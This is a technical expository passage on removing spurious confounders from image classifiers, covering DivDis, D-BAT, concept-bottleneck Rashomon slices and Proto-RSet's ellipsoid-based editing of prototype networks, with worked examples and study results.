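Another approach uses additional unlabelled images instead of masks. In these images, the label and the confounder don't always occur together. Suppose that all labelled gulls are over water, but the unlabelled images also include gulls in forests. If two models fit the labelled images but make different predictions on the unlabelled ones, they probably rely on different features.

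Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, uses one backbone with two or more heads, which are separate last layers. Each head learns to classify the labelled images. An additional term in the loss pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images towards statistical independence, by minimising their mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where a and b are the classes predicted by the two heads and the sum runs over all pairs of classes. A further term stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same class.

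The loss rewards independence rather than disagreement because two heads can disagree on every image while relying on the same feature. Take an unlabelled set with equal numbers of waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. If one head follows the bird and the other follows the background, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, so their mutual information I is 0. Two heads that both follow the background always agree, which gives I = log 2, or about 0.69. If one of them instead reverses every answer of the other, they never agree, but I is still 0.69. The reversed head still relies on the background, so the loss correctly penalizes it as much as an identical head.

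After training, a developer has to choose a head. Lee, Yao and Finn usually found the unlabelled images on which the heads differed most, obtained labels for 16 of them, and kept the more accurate head. They also showed that attribution maps could guide the choice. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and each part determined the label in training. On one training image, the two heads predicted the same class, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the photograph. Someone who knows the task is to recognise vehicles can pick the head whose map highlighted the photograph, without new labels.

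On their version of Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for the two-network ensemble. Using only four labelled images to choose the head, it did better than two methods that used 128 such images for further training. Its worst-group accuracy was lower on CelebA, the celebrity portraits, at 55.0%. A method that gives extra weight to misclassified training images reached 81.1% there when tuned for worst-group accuracy, but only 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

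D-BAT, a similar method, trains complete networks one after another instead of heads on a shared backbone. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*. They train the first network in the ordinary way. For two classes, the loss for the second network then includes, for every unlabelled image, the term

−log[ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

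where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to classes 0 and 1. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the term is −log 0.18, or about 1.71. If the second network gives it 0.1 instead, the term falls to −log 0.82, or about 0.20.

Separate networks take more compute to train, but Pagliardini and colleagues note that they are not limited to the features that a fixed, shared backbone has kept.

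On digits whose colour matched the label in training but was random in the test, ordinary training gave 12.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of two D-BAT networks reached 90.2%. On images that joined a digit to a car or truck, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled images showed cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% when they showed other objects and animals, such as frogs and cats. On the ordinary Waterbirds training set, where 5% of the backgrounds break the pattern, D-BAT raised test accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%.

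### When disagreement training fails

Pagliardini and colleagues describe one way their method can fail. If the unlabelled images look different from the training images, for instance because they came from another camera, the second network can learn to tell the two sets apart. It can then make the same predictions as the first network on images that resemble the training images and different predictions on all others. This achieves a low loss without requiring the network to use a new feature of the object.

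*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods more systematically by varying the share of unlabelled images in which the confounder agrees with the true label. DivDis worked best when the share was one half, because the sound rule and the confounder are then independent. D-BAT worked best when the share was zero, because it pushes the second network to disagree with the first on every image, and only at that share does the sound rule disagree with the confounder on every image. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. When the share is one, neither method can separate the two rules.

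DivDis therefore achieved its strong Waterbirds result under favourable conditions, because its unlabelled images were the original validation set, which has an even mix of backgrounds. A developer who doesn't know the confounder can't check whether new photographs have a suitable mix, and so can't use the mix to choose between the methods.

The choice of network matters too. Benoit and colleagues tried several combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds and on photographs and drawings of household objects. The best combination beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy predicted these results poorly, since the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did badly in every case.

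Training more models didn't raise worst-group accuracy. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, the best D-BAT model scored 57.1% whether there were two, three, four or five to choose from. DivDis fell from 49.4% with two heads to 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues assumed a judge who always picks the best model available, so these failures come from the models themselves rather than from the choice among them.

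Benoit and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. With two classes, n unlabelled images can be labelled in 2ⁿ ways, and a flexible network could produce any of these labellings while still fitting the training images. They prove that even 2n − 1 models can disagree with one another on at least half of the images without any of them being more accurate than chance. Disagreement alone therefore cannot identify the sound rule. In practice, the methods succeed when the architecture and its pretraining make that rule one of the easier ones to learn.

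*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a form of disagreement training that needs no additional set of unlabelled images, which would remove one of these difficulties. The dependence on architecture is a separate problem, because it arises from what networks learn easily.

### Concept bottleneck models that use different concepts

Feng and colleagues' method, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, produces concept bottleneck models that differ in their predicted concepts. They call the result a Rashomon slice, a small group of models from the Rashomon set that are as different from one another as the method can make them. Proto-RSet changes only the last layer, whereas varying the concepts also changes earlier layers and could give a user models that process the image differently rather than only weighing the same concepts differently.

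All the models in a slice share one pretrained backbone with frozen weights. Each model then adds its own small correction to certain weight matrices in the backbone. If W is a shared matrix, model m uses

W + UₘVₘ,

where Uₘ is tall and narrow and Vₘ is short and wide. For a matrix of 384 by 384 numbers, a correction of rank 8 needs 2 × 384 × 8 = 6,144 numbers instead of 147,456. Each model also has its own layers for predicting concepts and for turning them into classes. By the definitions used here, this is a form of editing, because the original backbone weights don't change, although the corrections do alter the features that the backbone produces.

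Feng and colleagues train ten such models together. Training minimises

maxₘ L_class(m) + λ · maxₘ L_concept(m) − α · (average diversity),

where the diversity of a model is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the other models' predicted concepts. The two maxima pick out the largest class loss and the largest concept loss in the group. This discourages the method from making one model very different by letting its accuracy collapse.

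Training can reward models for predicting concepts differently even though each concept has a correct answer, because each prediction is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose that a positive number means "present" and that an animal has both stripes and claws. One model predicts 4 for stripes and 0.5 for claws, and another predicts 0.5 for stripes and 4 for claws. Both are right about both concepts, but the cosine similarity between their predictions is only about 0.25, and the last layer would receive very different inputs from them.

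This freedom could let a model encode extra information about the class in its concept values. Feng and colleagues checked for this leakage on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 85 labelled concepts, by comparing the slice with similar models trained without the diversity term. The slice had slightly less leakage by both of their measures.

To decide which models belong to the Rashomon set, Feng and colleagues added the share of class predictions that were wrong to the share of concept predictions that were wrong on validation images. The reference model was the best of ten concept bottleneck models trained from different seeds. A model qualified if its total was at most 0.03 above the reference model's. They describe this as about 1.5 percentage points each for classes and concepts, but because the rule uses the sum, a model that predicts concepts as well as the reference could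 be three points worse on classes.

They then ranked each qualifying model's concepts by their influence on its predictions and counted how many different concepts appeared in at least one model's top ten.

| Dataset | Rashomon slice | New seeds | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 59 | 43 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 61 | 36 | 14 |
| CUB (birds) | 63 | 51 | no model qualified |
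| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 57 | 36 | no model qualified |
| CelebA (faces) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

CelebA had only six concepts in this set-up, so every method used all of them. In the other rows, a method with fewer qualifying models has fewer chances to add a concept, which may explain part of the difference.

In a more direct test on tiger images, Feng and colleagues took eight concepts, such as "stripes" and "claws", and reversed the models' predicted values for five at a time. When the same five were reversed, some models lost no accuracy and others lost up to 99.5%. The models therefore depend on different concepts, at least in the step from concepts to class. The test does not show which parts of the photograph led a model to predict "stripes".

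Training ten models on AwA2 took 2.81 GiB of memory with the slice, compared with 37.09 GiB from new seeds, and the slice had 1.2% as many trainable weights. Most of the memory saving comes from processing the models one at a time within each training step, so that the computer stores intermediate results for only one model. Processing them this way without the low-rank corrections reduced memory use to 4.66 GiB.

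However, training the slice on AwA2 took roughly 41 hours, compared with 8 for the models from new seeds. The slice needed 176 passes through the images instead of 34, and each pass took about 14 minutes in both cases. A larger slice isn't necessarily better. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of models on CIFAR-10 from 10 to 30, the losses rose and two of the three measures of diversity fell.

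Once the slice exists, a user can switch models without further training. In Feng and colleagues' example, one model gives a lot of weight to the concept "jungle" when it classifies deer. A user who considers this unsound can choose another model of similar accuracy that relies less on that concept. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the second model does better on deer in unusual surroundings. They also warn that people could cherry-pick from a set of equally accurate models.

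None of their experiments used a planted confounder. The "confounding classes" in one experiment are species that look alike, such as the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Combining the models in the slice gave 92.0% accuracy on buntings and 81.3% on grosbeaks, compared with 88.7% and 72.7% for models from new seeds. That is a useful gain on a hard pair, but it doesn't show that the slice would contain a sound model if every bunting in the training set had the same background.

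### Different predictions, different reasons and better reasons

Suppose a developer takes the background classifier for Waterbirds and flips its prediction on a random 1% of images. The new model makes different predictions, but it still relies on the background for the other 99%. If the waterbird photographs also happen to be bluer, a third model could classify images by their average colour, which is a different reason but no better than the background. A model that relies on the bird uses a better reason, even if it makes the same predictions on the training set.

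The evidence for DIVERSE shows that its models make different predictions. For the Rashomon slice, the reversed tiger concepts are evidence that the models also reason differently. Evidence that some models reason better comes from Decoy MNIST and the tests of DivDis and D-BAT, where the researchers knew the confounder and could measure accuracy on images that broke its link with the label. In each case, they identified the sounder model using information from outside the training labels, such as a mask over the grey squares, labels for disputed images, or the knowledge that the task was to recognise vehicles rather than digits.

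## How can a user edit a classifier in seconds by moving within a set of good models?

People who know enough about a subject to recognise a sounder model often can't retrain a network. A dermatologist, for example, can see that a prototype shows healthy skin beside a lesion. Donnelly and colleagues designed Proto-RSet so that such an expert can edit a ProtoPNet. A machine-learning specialist first trains one network and computes a compact description of the good last layers it could use. The expert can then remove or require prototypes. Removing one takes at most a few seconds because it needs only matrix algebra, with no further training.

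### The interaction bottleneck

Without a tool for moving within a set of good models, an expert who finds a flaw has to explain it to a machine-learning specialist, who turns the objection into a constraint or an extra loss term and retrains the network. The expert then inspects the new model and may find another flaw. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this an interaction bottleneck. Standard training produces one model at a time, and experts often cannot fully describe what they want in advance, so the process normally takes several rounds.

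For a ProtoPNet, Donnelly and colleagues estimate that a few rounds of retraining can take days or weeks. Moffett, Willard and colleagues note in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) that prototype networks are difficult to train because they are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. For most of their reference models, Donnelly and colleagues spent 72 hours of processor time searching for good settings. Retraining also may not fix the flaw, because an extra loss term only penalizes the network for using an unwanted prototype, and the new model may still use it.

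### Ellipsoids of good additive models

Proto-RSet adapts a method that Zhong and colleagues developed for tables of data, such as medical records. Their models are generalized additive models, which give each variable its own curve and add up the results:

score = ω₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

A logistic function turns the score into a probability, for example of diabetes. Each curve is a step function with one weight for each range of values, so a model is a list of weights. Users can plot the curves and object to their shapes. In one diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure jumped at a reading of about 60, and a user might want it to fall steadily instead.

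When the steps are fixed, the loss is a convex function of the weights. It is shaped like a bowl, so the weights with a loss below a given level form one connected region around the bottom. Zhong and colleagues approximate this region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as there are weights. They start from an ellipsoid based on the curvature of the loss at its lowest point, then adjust its shape and centre to make it as large as possible while keeping almost all of its models within the tolerance. On four datasets, this took between 12 seconds and just over 7 minutes.

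Once the ellipsoid exists, many edits become small optimisation problems. Finding a good model whose blood pressure curve never rises took 0.04 seconds. Merging neighbouring steps requires their weights to be equal, and the models that meet this condition lie on a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Computing the slice took less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 300 to 1,100 seconds for fitting a new ellipsoid. Proto-RSet uses the same kind of slice to remove prototypes.

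### From a trained ProtoPNet to an ellipsoid

The loss of a whole image network is not convex, and good weights can lie in many separate regions. Donnelly and colleagues therefore freeze the backbone and prototypes of a trained reference ProtoPNet, so that only the last-layer weights w can change. Each training image then reduces to a fixed list of similarities, one for each prototype, and choosing w becomes multiclass logistic regression, which is a convex problem.

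The next step is to find the weights w* with the lowest loss ℓ(w), which is the average cross-entropy on the training images plus a small penalty on large weights. These may differ from the last layer of the reference model, which Donnelly and colleagues trained with a different penalty. Near w*, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss:

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + gᵀ(w − w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

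The vector g contains the slopes of the loss at w*. They are all zero because w* is the lowest point, so the middle term vanishes. The Hessian H is a square table of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. If θ is the highest loss that the user will accept, the approximate Rashomon set contains every w for which

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − ℓ(w*).

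This is an ellipsoid with w* at its centre. The right-hand side is the allowed increase in loss, which corresponds to the tolerance ε in the general definition of a Rashomon set. Donnelly and colleagues usually set θ to 1.1 times ℓ(w*), which allows a 10% increase.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, use the same construction, including for the last layer of a network with frozen features, to give people such as refused loan applicants advice that remains valid if the lender switches to another good model. They point out that the Rashomon set is exactly an ellipsoid for linear models with a squared-error loss and a penalty on squared weights, but only approximately one for the logistic loss. The ellipsoid is bounded only if H is positive definite, meaning that every change in the weights raises the predicted loss. If two prototypes of a class had the same similarity in every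 training image, shifting weight from one to the other would not change any score, and the ellipsoid would be infinitely long in that direction. The penalty on squared weights prevents this.

The entries of H show which prototypes can replace each other. For prototypes i and j of the same class, the entry is the average over the training images of

p(1 − p) · sᵢ · sⱼ,

where p is the predicted probability of the class and sᵢ and sⱼ are the two similarities. (The penalty adds a little on the diagonal, and the appendix of the paper prints the opposite sign because it differentiates the log-likelihood instead of the loss.) The entry is large if both prototypes respond strongly to the same images. Images that the model classifies with confidence contribute little, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

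A full last layer would make H too large. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the layer has 400,000 weights, so H has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues therefore let each prototype count only towards its own class and fix all its other weights at zero, which leaves 2,000 weights and 4 million entries. They report that this reduces the memory for H from 5.12 terabytes to 128 megabytes, but these figures count bits rather than bytes. At 32 bits per entry, H shrinks from 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes, which fits easily on an ordinary laptop.

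The restriction also makes the model easier to interpret, since the evidence that a bird is a gull comes only from its resemblance to gull prototypes, not from its lack of resemblance to a tern. However, the ellipsoid does not require the remaining weights to be positive.

### Sampling models

An example with two prototypes makes the geometry concrete. Suppose that the class "gull" has one prototype that shows water and another that shows a wing. The best weights are 3 for water and 2 for the wing, so w* = (3, 2), and the allowed increase in loss is 0.1. H has 0.10 on the diagonal and 0.09 off it, because the two prototypes respond to nearly the same training images. If the water weight changes by a and the wing weight by b, the predicted increase in loss is

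½ (0.10a² + 2 × 0.09ab + 0.10b²).

To sample a model, Proto-RSet picks a random direction d and walks from w* in that direction. The new weights are w* + τd, with

τ = √( 2κ(θ − ℓ(w*)) / dᵀHd ),

where κ is a random number between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, the walk ends at the border of the ellipsoid.

If both weights rise equally, the border is close, at about (3.7, 2.7). If the wing weight rises as much as the water weight falls, the border is farther away, at about (−0.2, 5.2). The ellipsoid is therefore long and thin, and the models along its long axis trade weight on one prototype for weight on the other. They score a typical gull photograph similarly but for different reasons.

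In Donnelly and colleagues' formula, κ is the share of the allowed loss increase that the model uses, although they describe it as the share of the distance to the border. The predicted loss rises with the square of the distance, so the share of the distance is √κ. With κ = 0.25, the model uses a quarter of the allowed increase and lies halfway to the border.

Sampling from the set of good models can show whether an odd feature of one model is typical. In a model for predicting deaths in intensive care, the curve for a measure of lung function dipped suddenly at one point, so Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, but in some of the others the curve jumped upwards at the same point. Few patients had values in that range, so the data hardly constrained the curve there.

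Moving in random directions is a poor way to find a model with a particular property. With thousands of weights, almost every random direction includes some changes that raise the loss steeply, so the walk ends before it has moved far in any direction where the loss rises slowly. An expert who objects to a prototype can reach a suitable model directly by removing that prototype.

### Removing a prototype

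A model stops using a prototype when the prototype's weight is exactly zero. All last layers where this is true lie on a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in many dimensions. Proto-RSet computes where the hyperplane cuts the ellipsoid. If they don't meet, every model in the approximate Rashomon set uses the prototype, and Proto-RSet reports to the user that it can't be removed.

Suppose that the expert wants to remove the water prototype. Setting its weight to zero and leaving the wing weight at 2 gives a = −3 and b = 0, so the predicted increase in loss is ½ × 0.10 × 9 = 0.45. This is far above the allowance of 0.1. But the wing weight can change too, and the predicted loss is lowest when it rises by 3 × 0.09 / 0.10 = 2.7. With the wing weight at 4.7, the predicted increase is only

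½ (0.10 × 9 − 2 × 0.09 × 3 × 2.7 + 0.10 × 2.7²) = 0.0855,

so removal is allowed.

The two prototypes might instead respond to mostly different images, for instance because the wing is hidden in many photographs of gulls on water. The off-diagonal entry of H would then be smaller, say 0.02, and the wing would be a much poorer substitute.

| | Off-diagonal entry 0.09 | Off-diagonal entry 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
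| Increase in loss if only the water weight changes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Best wing weight after removal | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Increase in loss with that wing weight | 0.0855 | 0.432 |
| Removal within the allowance of 0.1? | yes | no |

The lowest possible cost of removing prototype j has a general formula,

wⱼ*² / ( 2 (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ ),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. This use of curvature is much older than Proto-RSet. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), used all the second derivatives of the error to decide which weights to remove from a trained network. They found this significantly better than judging weights by their size. The example shows why size is a poor guide, since the water weight is 3 in both columns of the table.

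The intersection of a hyperplane and an ellipsoid is an ellipsoid with one fewer dimension. *Ellipsoidal Calculus*, the documentation of a software toolbox for such operations, gives formulas for its centre and size. In the example, the formulas give a new centre of (0, 4.7), which is the best model without the water prototype. Removing that prototype leaves 0.0145 of the 0.1 allowance, so the wing weight can still vary between about 4.2 and 5.2. Because the result is another ellipsoid, the expert can sample from it or remove another prototype in the same way.

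Each removal uses part of the same allowance, so the order can matter. The expert could instead remove only the wing prototype by raising the water weight to 4.8, which would use 0.038 of the allowance. Removing both would take 1.19, which is more than the allowance, so whichever prototype the expert removes first, the other has to stay. If an expert objects to several prototypes and suspects that not all of them can be removed, it makes sense to start with the worst.

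Removing a prototype can therefore change the remaining weights considerably. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird models, removing a prototype for the least auklet raised the weight of another prototype of that species from 5.014 to 9.029. The added weight tends to go to prototypes that respond to the same training images as the removed one. In the gull example, that prototype shows a wing, but the calculation would be identical if it showed another patch of water. An expert who removes a confounded prototype may find that a similar one has gained weight, so they have to look at the model again after every edit.

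Zhong and colleagues handle edits that fall outside the Rashomon set differently. Their method finds the weights inside the ellipsoid that are closest to the ones the user requested. When they asked for a blood pressure curve without its jump, the closest good model still had a small one. In the gull example, a request for (0, 2) would give about (0.95, 2.75), although the ellipsoid also contains (0, 4.7), where the water weight is zero. This compromise makes sense for adjusting the shape of a curve, but an exact zero is safer for a confounder, because even a small weight can change the prediction for some images.

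### Requiring a prototype

An expert who wants the model to rely more on a good prototype can also require its weight to be at least some number α. The last layers that satisfy this lie on one side of a hyperplane. Cutting an ellipsoid along that hyperplane leaves a shape with a flat face, and the formulas for sampling and removal only work on ellipsoids. Donnelly and colleagues therefore apply all removals before any requirements.

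The method finds a suitable model by minimising the predicted increase in loss subject to wⱼ ≥ α for every required prototype j. This is a convex quadratic program, which existing solvers can solve quickly and reliably. If the minimum is within the allowance, the resulting model meets all the requirements. Otherwise, the approximate Rashomon set contains no such model.

Suppose the expert keeps the water prototype but requires a wing weight of at least 4. With the off-diagonal entry at 0.09, the best solution has a water weight of 1.2 and a wing weight of 4, and it raises the loss by 0.038. A minimum wing weight of 6 would raise the loss by 0.152, which exceeds the allowance. Requiring a good prototype can reduce the weight of a confounded one, but only removing the confounded prototype guarantees that its weight is zero.

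### Adding candidate prototypes

If the expert's demands leave no acceptable model, Proto-RSet can add as many new prototypes as desired without retraining the backbone. For each one, it uses the internal features of a random cell in the grid of a random training image. It then computes a new w*, H and ellipsoid for the enlarged set of prototypes and reapplies the expert's earlier demands.

In the earlier case, the water and wing prototypes respond to mostly different images, so removing water would raise the loss by 0.432. Suppose one of the new prototypes shows a gull's head. The best model gives it a weight of 0 because the water and wing prototypes make it redundant. The head prototype responds to nearly the same images as the water prototype, so their shared entry in H is 0.09, compared with 0.02 for the head and wing. Removing water now raises the loss least if the head weight increases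 from 0 to about 2.7 and the wing weight stays almost unchanged. The loss then rises by only 0.085, which is small enough to allow the removal.

Adding 25 random prototypes to a skin-lesion model also let Donnelly and colleagues make a removal that had been impossible before. Nine of the 25 mainly showed the background, so they had to remove those too. Random patches of confounded images will often contain the confounder, so every addition gives the expert more to check.

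### What the guarantee covers

The published abstract describes performance guarantees "with respect to the training set". More exactly, every model in the ellipsoid has a predicted training loss of at most θ. This prediction uses the second-order approximation and assumes that the backbone and prototypes stay fixed. The weight of a removed prototype is exactly zero. The method does not bound the true training loss or the accuracy on new images.

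The approximation can be very inaccurate when the weights change a lot. Suppose a two-class problem has a single prototype with a similarity of 1 in every image, and 95% of the images belong to its class. The best weight is log 19, or about 2.94. If the weight falls to zero, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.21, but it actually rises by 0.49. The error should be much smaller when another prototype makes up for the removed one, because the scores on the training images then change little.

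Zhong and colleagues measured how many models in an ellipsoid are within the tolerance. Proto-RSet's kind of ellipsoid, based on curvature alone, did worse than their adjusted version but better than the other simple methods they tried. With larger tolerances, it sometimes came close to the adjusted version. Their models were for tabular data and much smaller than the last layer of a ProtoPNet, so this is only indirect evidence about Proto-RSet. However, a practitioner can check the model they choose by calculating its exact loss. This is quick because the similarities for the training images are fixed and can be stored, so only the last layer changes.

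Even an exact bound on the training loss would not show that a model's reasoning is sound. A formula from Turbal and colleagues makes this clear in the gull example. For an image with similarities x, the scores that models in the ellipsoid can give range from

w*ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) to w*ᵀx + √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

Suppose a similarity of 1 means a feature is present, 0 means it is absent, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.09. If an image contains both the wing and the water, the models give "gull" a score between 3.5 and 6.5. With the wing but no water, the scores range from −1.2 to 5.2. The models largely agree on gulls over water, which dominate the training data, but disagree widely about gulls on land. We can therefore infer little from their shared low loss about how they score gulls on land.

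If the training set contains a confounder, using it lowers the training loss. The model at the centre of the ellipsoid therefore tends to rely on the confounder, and a model that ignores it may fall outside. When Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on deliberately confounded bird images, they raised θ from 1.1 to 1.2 times the lowest loss because the training loss was a less accurate measure of performance there. If the lowest loss in the gull example were 1.0, this would double the permitted increase in loss from 0.1 to 0.2. That would still be too little to remove the water prototype in the case where removing it raises the loss by 0.432. A practitioner can raise θ further, but each increase weakens the guarantee.

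Collecting a few images that break the link may not help much. According to a theorem in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a model in the Rashomon set for one dataset also belongs to the set for a slightly changed dataset if the tolerance rises in proportion to the share of changed examples. Models found earlier therefore remain good after a practitioner corrects some labels, but a confounded model can also stay in the set after the practitioner adds a handful of gulls on land. A bound of this kind holds only if there is a limit on how much one image can add to the loss. The error rate has such a limit but cross-entropy does not, so a few very confident mistakes could still push a model out of the ellipsoid.

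When Proto-RSet reports that a prototype can't be removed, it means that removing it would raise the predicted training loss too much, given the current features, prototypes and value of θ. The prototype may still be unsound, and the task may not require it. A water prototype, for instance, can be impossible to remove just because nearly every gull in the training set is over water. Adding a head prototype was enough to change the answer in the example. In other cases the practitioner may need different training images or a different backbone.

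Freezing the backbone also narrows the choice of models, and Feng and colleagues argue that varying only the last layer gives little insight into other ways of reasoning that the data would support. Turbal and colleagues acknowledge that, for neural networks, their ellipsoids similarly describe only the good models near one trained network. Proto-RSet offers a narrower choice of models so that it can give a fast, clear answer to each request.

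## Does real-time editing remove confounders in practice?

Proto-RSet takes seconds to remove the prototypes a user marks, usually with little loss of accuracy. Whether the edited classifier stops relying on the confounder is much less certain. To test the method, Donnelly and colleagues removed random prototypes from well-trained models, paid members of the public to clean up a deliberately confounded bird classifier, and cleaned up a skin-lesion classifier themselves. None of these experiments measured accuracy on images where relying on the confounder would give the wrong class.

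### Random removals

The first experiment used 18 reference models, one for each combination of three photograph collections (birds, cars and dogs) and six backbones. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes for each model. Donnelly and colleagues then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each model, one at a time, stopping early if no further removal was possible. For comparison, they removed prototypes in four other ways.

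| Method | Weight of a removed prototype | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | exactly zero | other last-layer weights move within the ellipsoid |
| Plain deletion | exactly zero | unchanged |
| Strict refit | exactly zero | other last-layer weights refitted |
| Penalised refit | discouraged by a penalty | other last-layer weights refitted |
| ProtoPDebug | discouraged by a penalty | network retrained |

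*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, by Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, introduced ProtoPDebug, the strongest earlier tool for removing confounders. ProtoPDebug is so slow that Donnelly and colleagues ran it only for 25, 75 and 100 removals.

With Proto-RSet, test accuracy stayed at its original level or rose slightly in all 18 cases. With plain deletion and ProtoPDebug, it fell as the number of removals grew. The preprint is inconsistent about the two refits. According to its text, the strict refit was the only alternative that kept accuracy up, but according to the caption of the accuracy figure, it was the penalised refit. In either case, at least one way of refitting the last layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet.

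Removing prototypes at random is a fairly easy test. The reference models had 8 to 16 prototypes for each of 200 bird species, or 1,600 to 3,200 in total. Removing 100 took away only 3% to 6% of them, or one for every two species on average. A confounder is more likely to affect several prototypes of the same class, and removing all of those leaves fewer substitutes.

The experiment also measured whether removed prototypes stay removed, by summing the absolute values of their remaining weights in each model. The total was approximately zero for Proto-RSet and plain deletion. For the penalised refit, it grew with the number of removals, because a penalty discourages nonzero weights but does not prevent them. If a confounder closely tracks the label, using it can easily lower the training loss by more than the penalty adds.

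Plain deletion was even faster than Proto-RSet because it only changes a number in a list. The refits and ProtoPDebug took orders of magnitude longer.

In a similar experiment, Donnelly and colleagues required up to 100 random prototypes to each have at least the average non-zero weight in the reference model's last layer. Proto-RSet again maintained accuracy, but accuracy fell dramatically when they instead set the weights to that value or refitted the last layer with a reward for using the required prototypes. It is unclear how often Proto-RSet ran out of acceptable models, because the appendix has the placeholder "n times" instead of a number.

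### What the ellipsoid adds to a refit

The strict refit is the simplest serious alternative to Proto-RSet. It fixes the unwanted weights at zero and adjusts the remaining weights to minimise training loss. Proto-RSet uses a quadratic approximation of that loss. After a removal, the centre of the remaining ellipsoid is the point that would be reached by one step of Newton's method, an optimisation technique based on second derivatives. If a strict refit minimises the same loss and runs until it converges, its training loss cannot be higher than that of any Proto-RSet model with the same prototypes removed.

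A strict refit also lets the user check whether a removal has raised the model's loss above the limit θ, using the exact loss instead of an approximation. Preserving accuracy and guaranteeing a zero weight therefore don't require a Rashomon set.

The ellipsoid's advantages are speed and choice. A refit has to run again after every removal and returns only one model, while the ellipsoid contains many that a user can sample. Its shape also shows roughly how much worse the model would get without each prototype, so an interface could mark in advance the prototypes that have to stay. How useful this is depends on how people use the tool, which the user study helps to show.

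### Coloured squares in bird photographs

For the user study, Donnelly and colleagues planted a confounder in the training images of CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They added a coloured square at a random position in every training image of the first 100 species. The colour depended on the species. Rhinoceros auklets, for example, had orange squares. Each square was a fifth of the image's width and height. The other 100 species had no squares, and neither did the validation and test images.

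They trained many ProtoPNets with a VGG-19 backbone on these images and chose one with a large gap between training and validation accuracy, which they took as a sign that it had overfitted to the squares. They identified 27 of the model's 1,509 prototypes by eye as clearly confounded. For each of these, the patch shown to users and the three training patches most similar to it each lay entirely on a coloured square.

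Donnelly and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in paid studies. They asked participants to remove prototypes that focused on the colour patches, using an interface that displayed all the prototypes and updated the model through Proto-RSet. The researchers excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished, either for finding two or fewer of the 27 clear cases or for removing more than two prototypes from images without a square. Four participants earned a bonus for finding every error within 30 minutes.

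The remaining 31 participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes (standard deviation 44.6). Donnelly and colleagues then gave each participant's whole list of removals to three of the other methods in a single pass. The table shows the average and standard deviation across participants.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
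| Penalised refit | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Plain deletion | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |

Proto-RSet needed about a forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time, even though the comparison favored ProtoPDebug. ProtoPDebug's time covers one training run, up to the point of highest validation accuracy, while Proto-RSet's covers every update during a participant's session.

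ProtoPDebug's average gain of 0.8 points is compatible with no change or a small loss, since the standard error is about 1.9 points (a standard deviation of 10.4 points across 31 participants). The wide spread matters more to a practitioner, who gets one model rather than the average of 31. ProtoPDebug sometimes produced a model that was much less accurate than the original, whereas the results for Proto-RSet and the penalised refit varied by less than a point.

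### Where the time goes

A session with Proto-RSet took 33.6 minutes on average, so computing made up about 6% of it. Participants spent the other 31.5 minutes or so looking at prototypes and deciding. If they had marked everything first and then run a single penalised refit, the total would have been about 40 minutes. With ProtoPDebug, it would have been about two hours.

The difference in computing time grows each time people inspect the new model and correct it again. Five rounds of feedback would take about 42 minutes with the penalised refit and almost eight hours with ProtoPDebug. Several rounds may well be necessary, since removing one confounded prototype can raise the weight of another.

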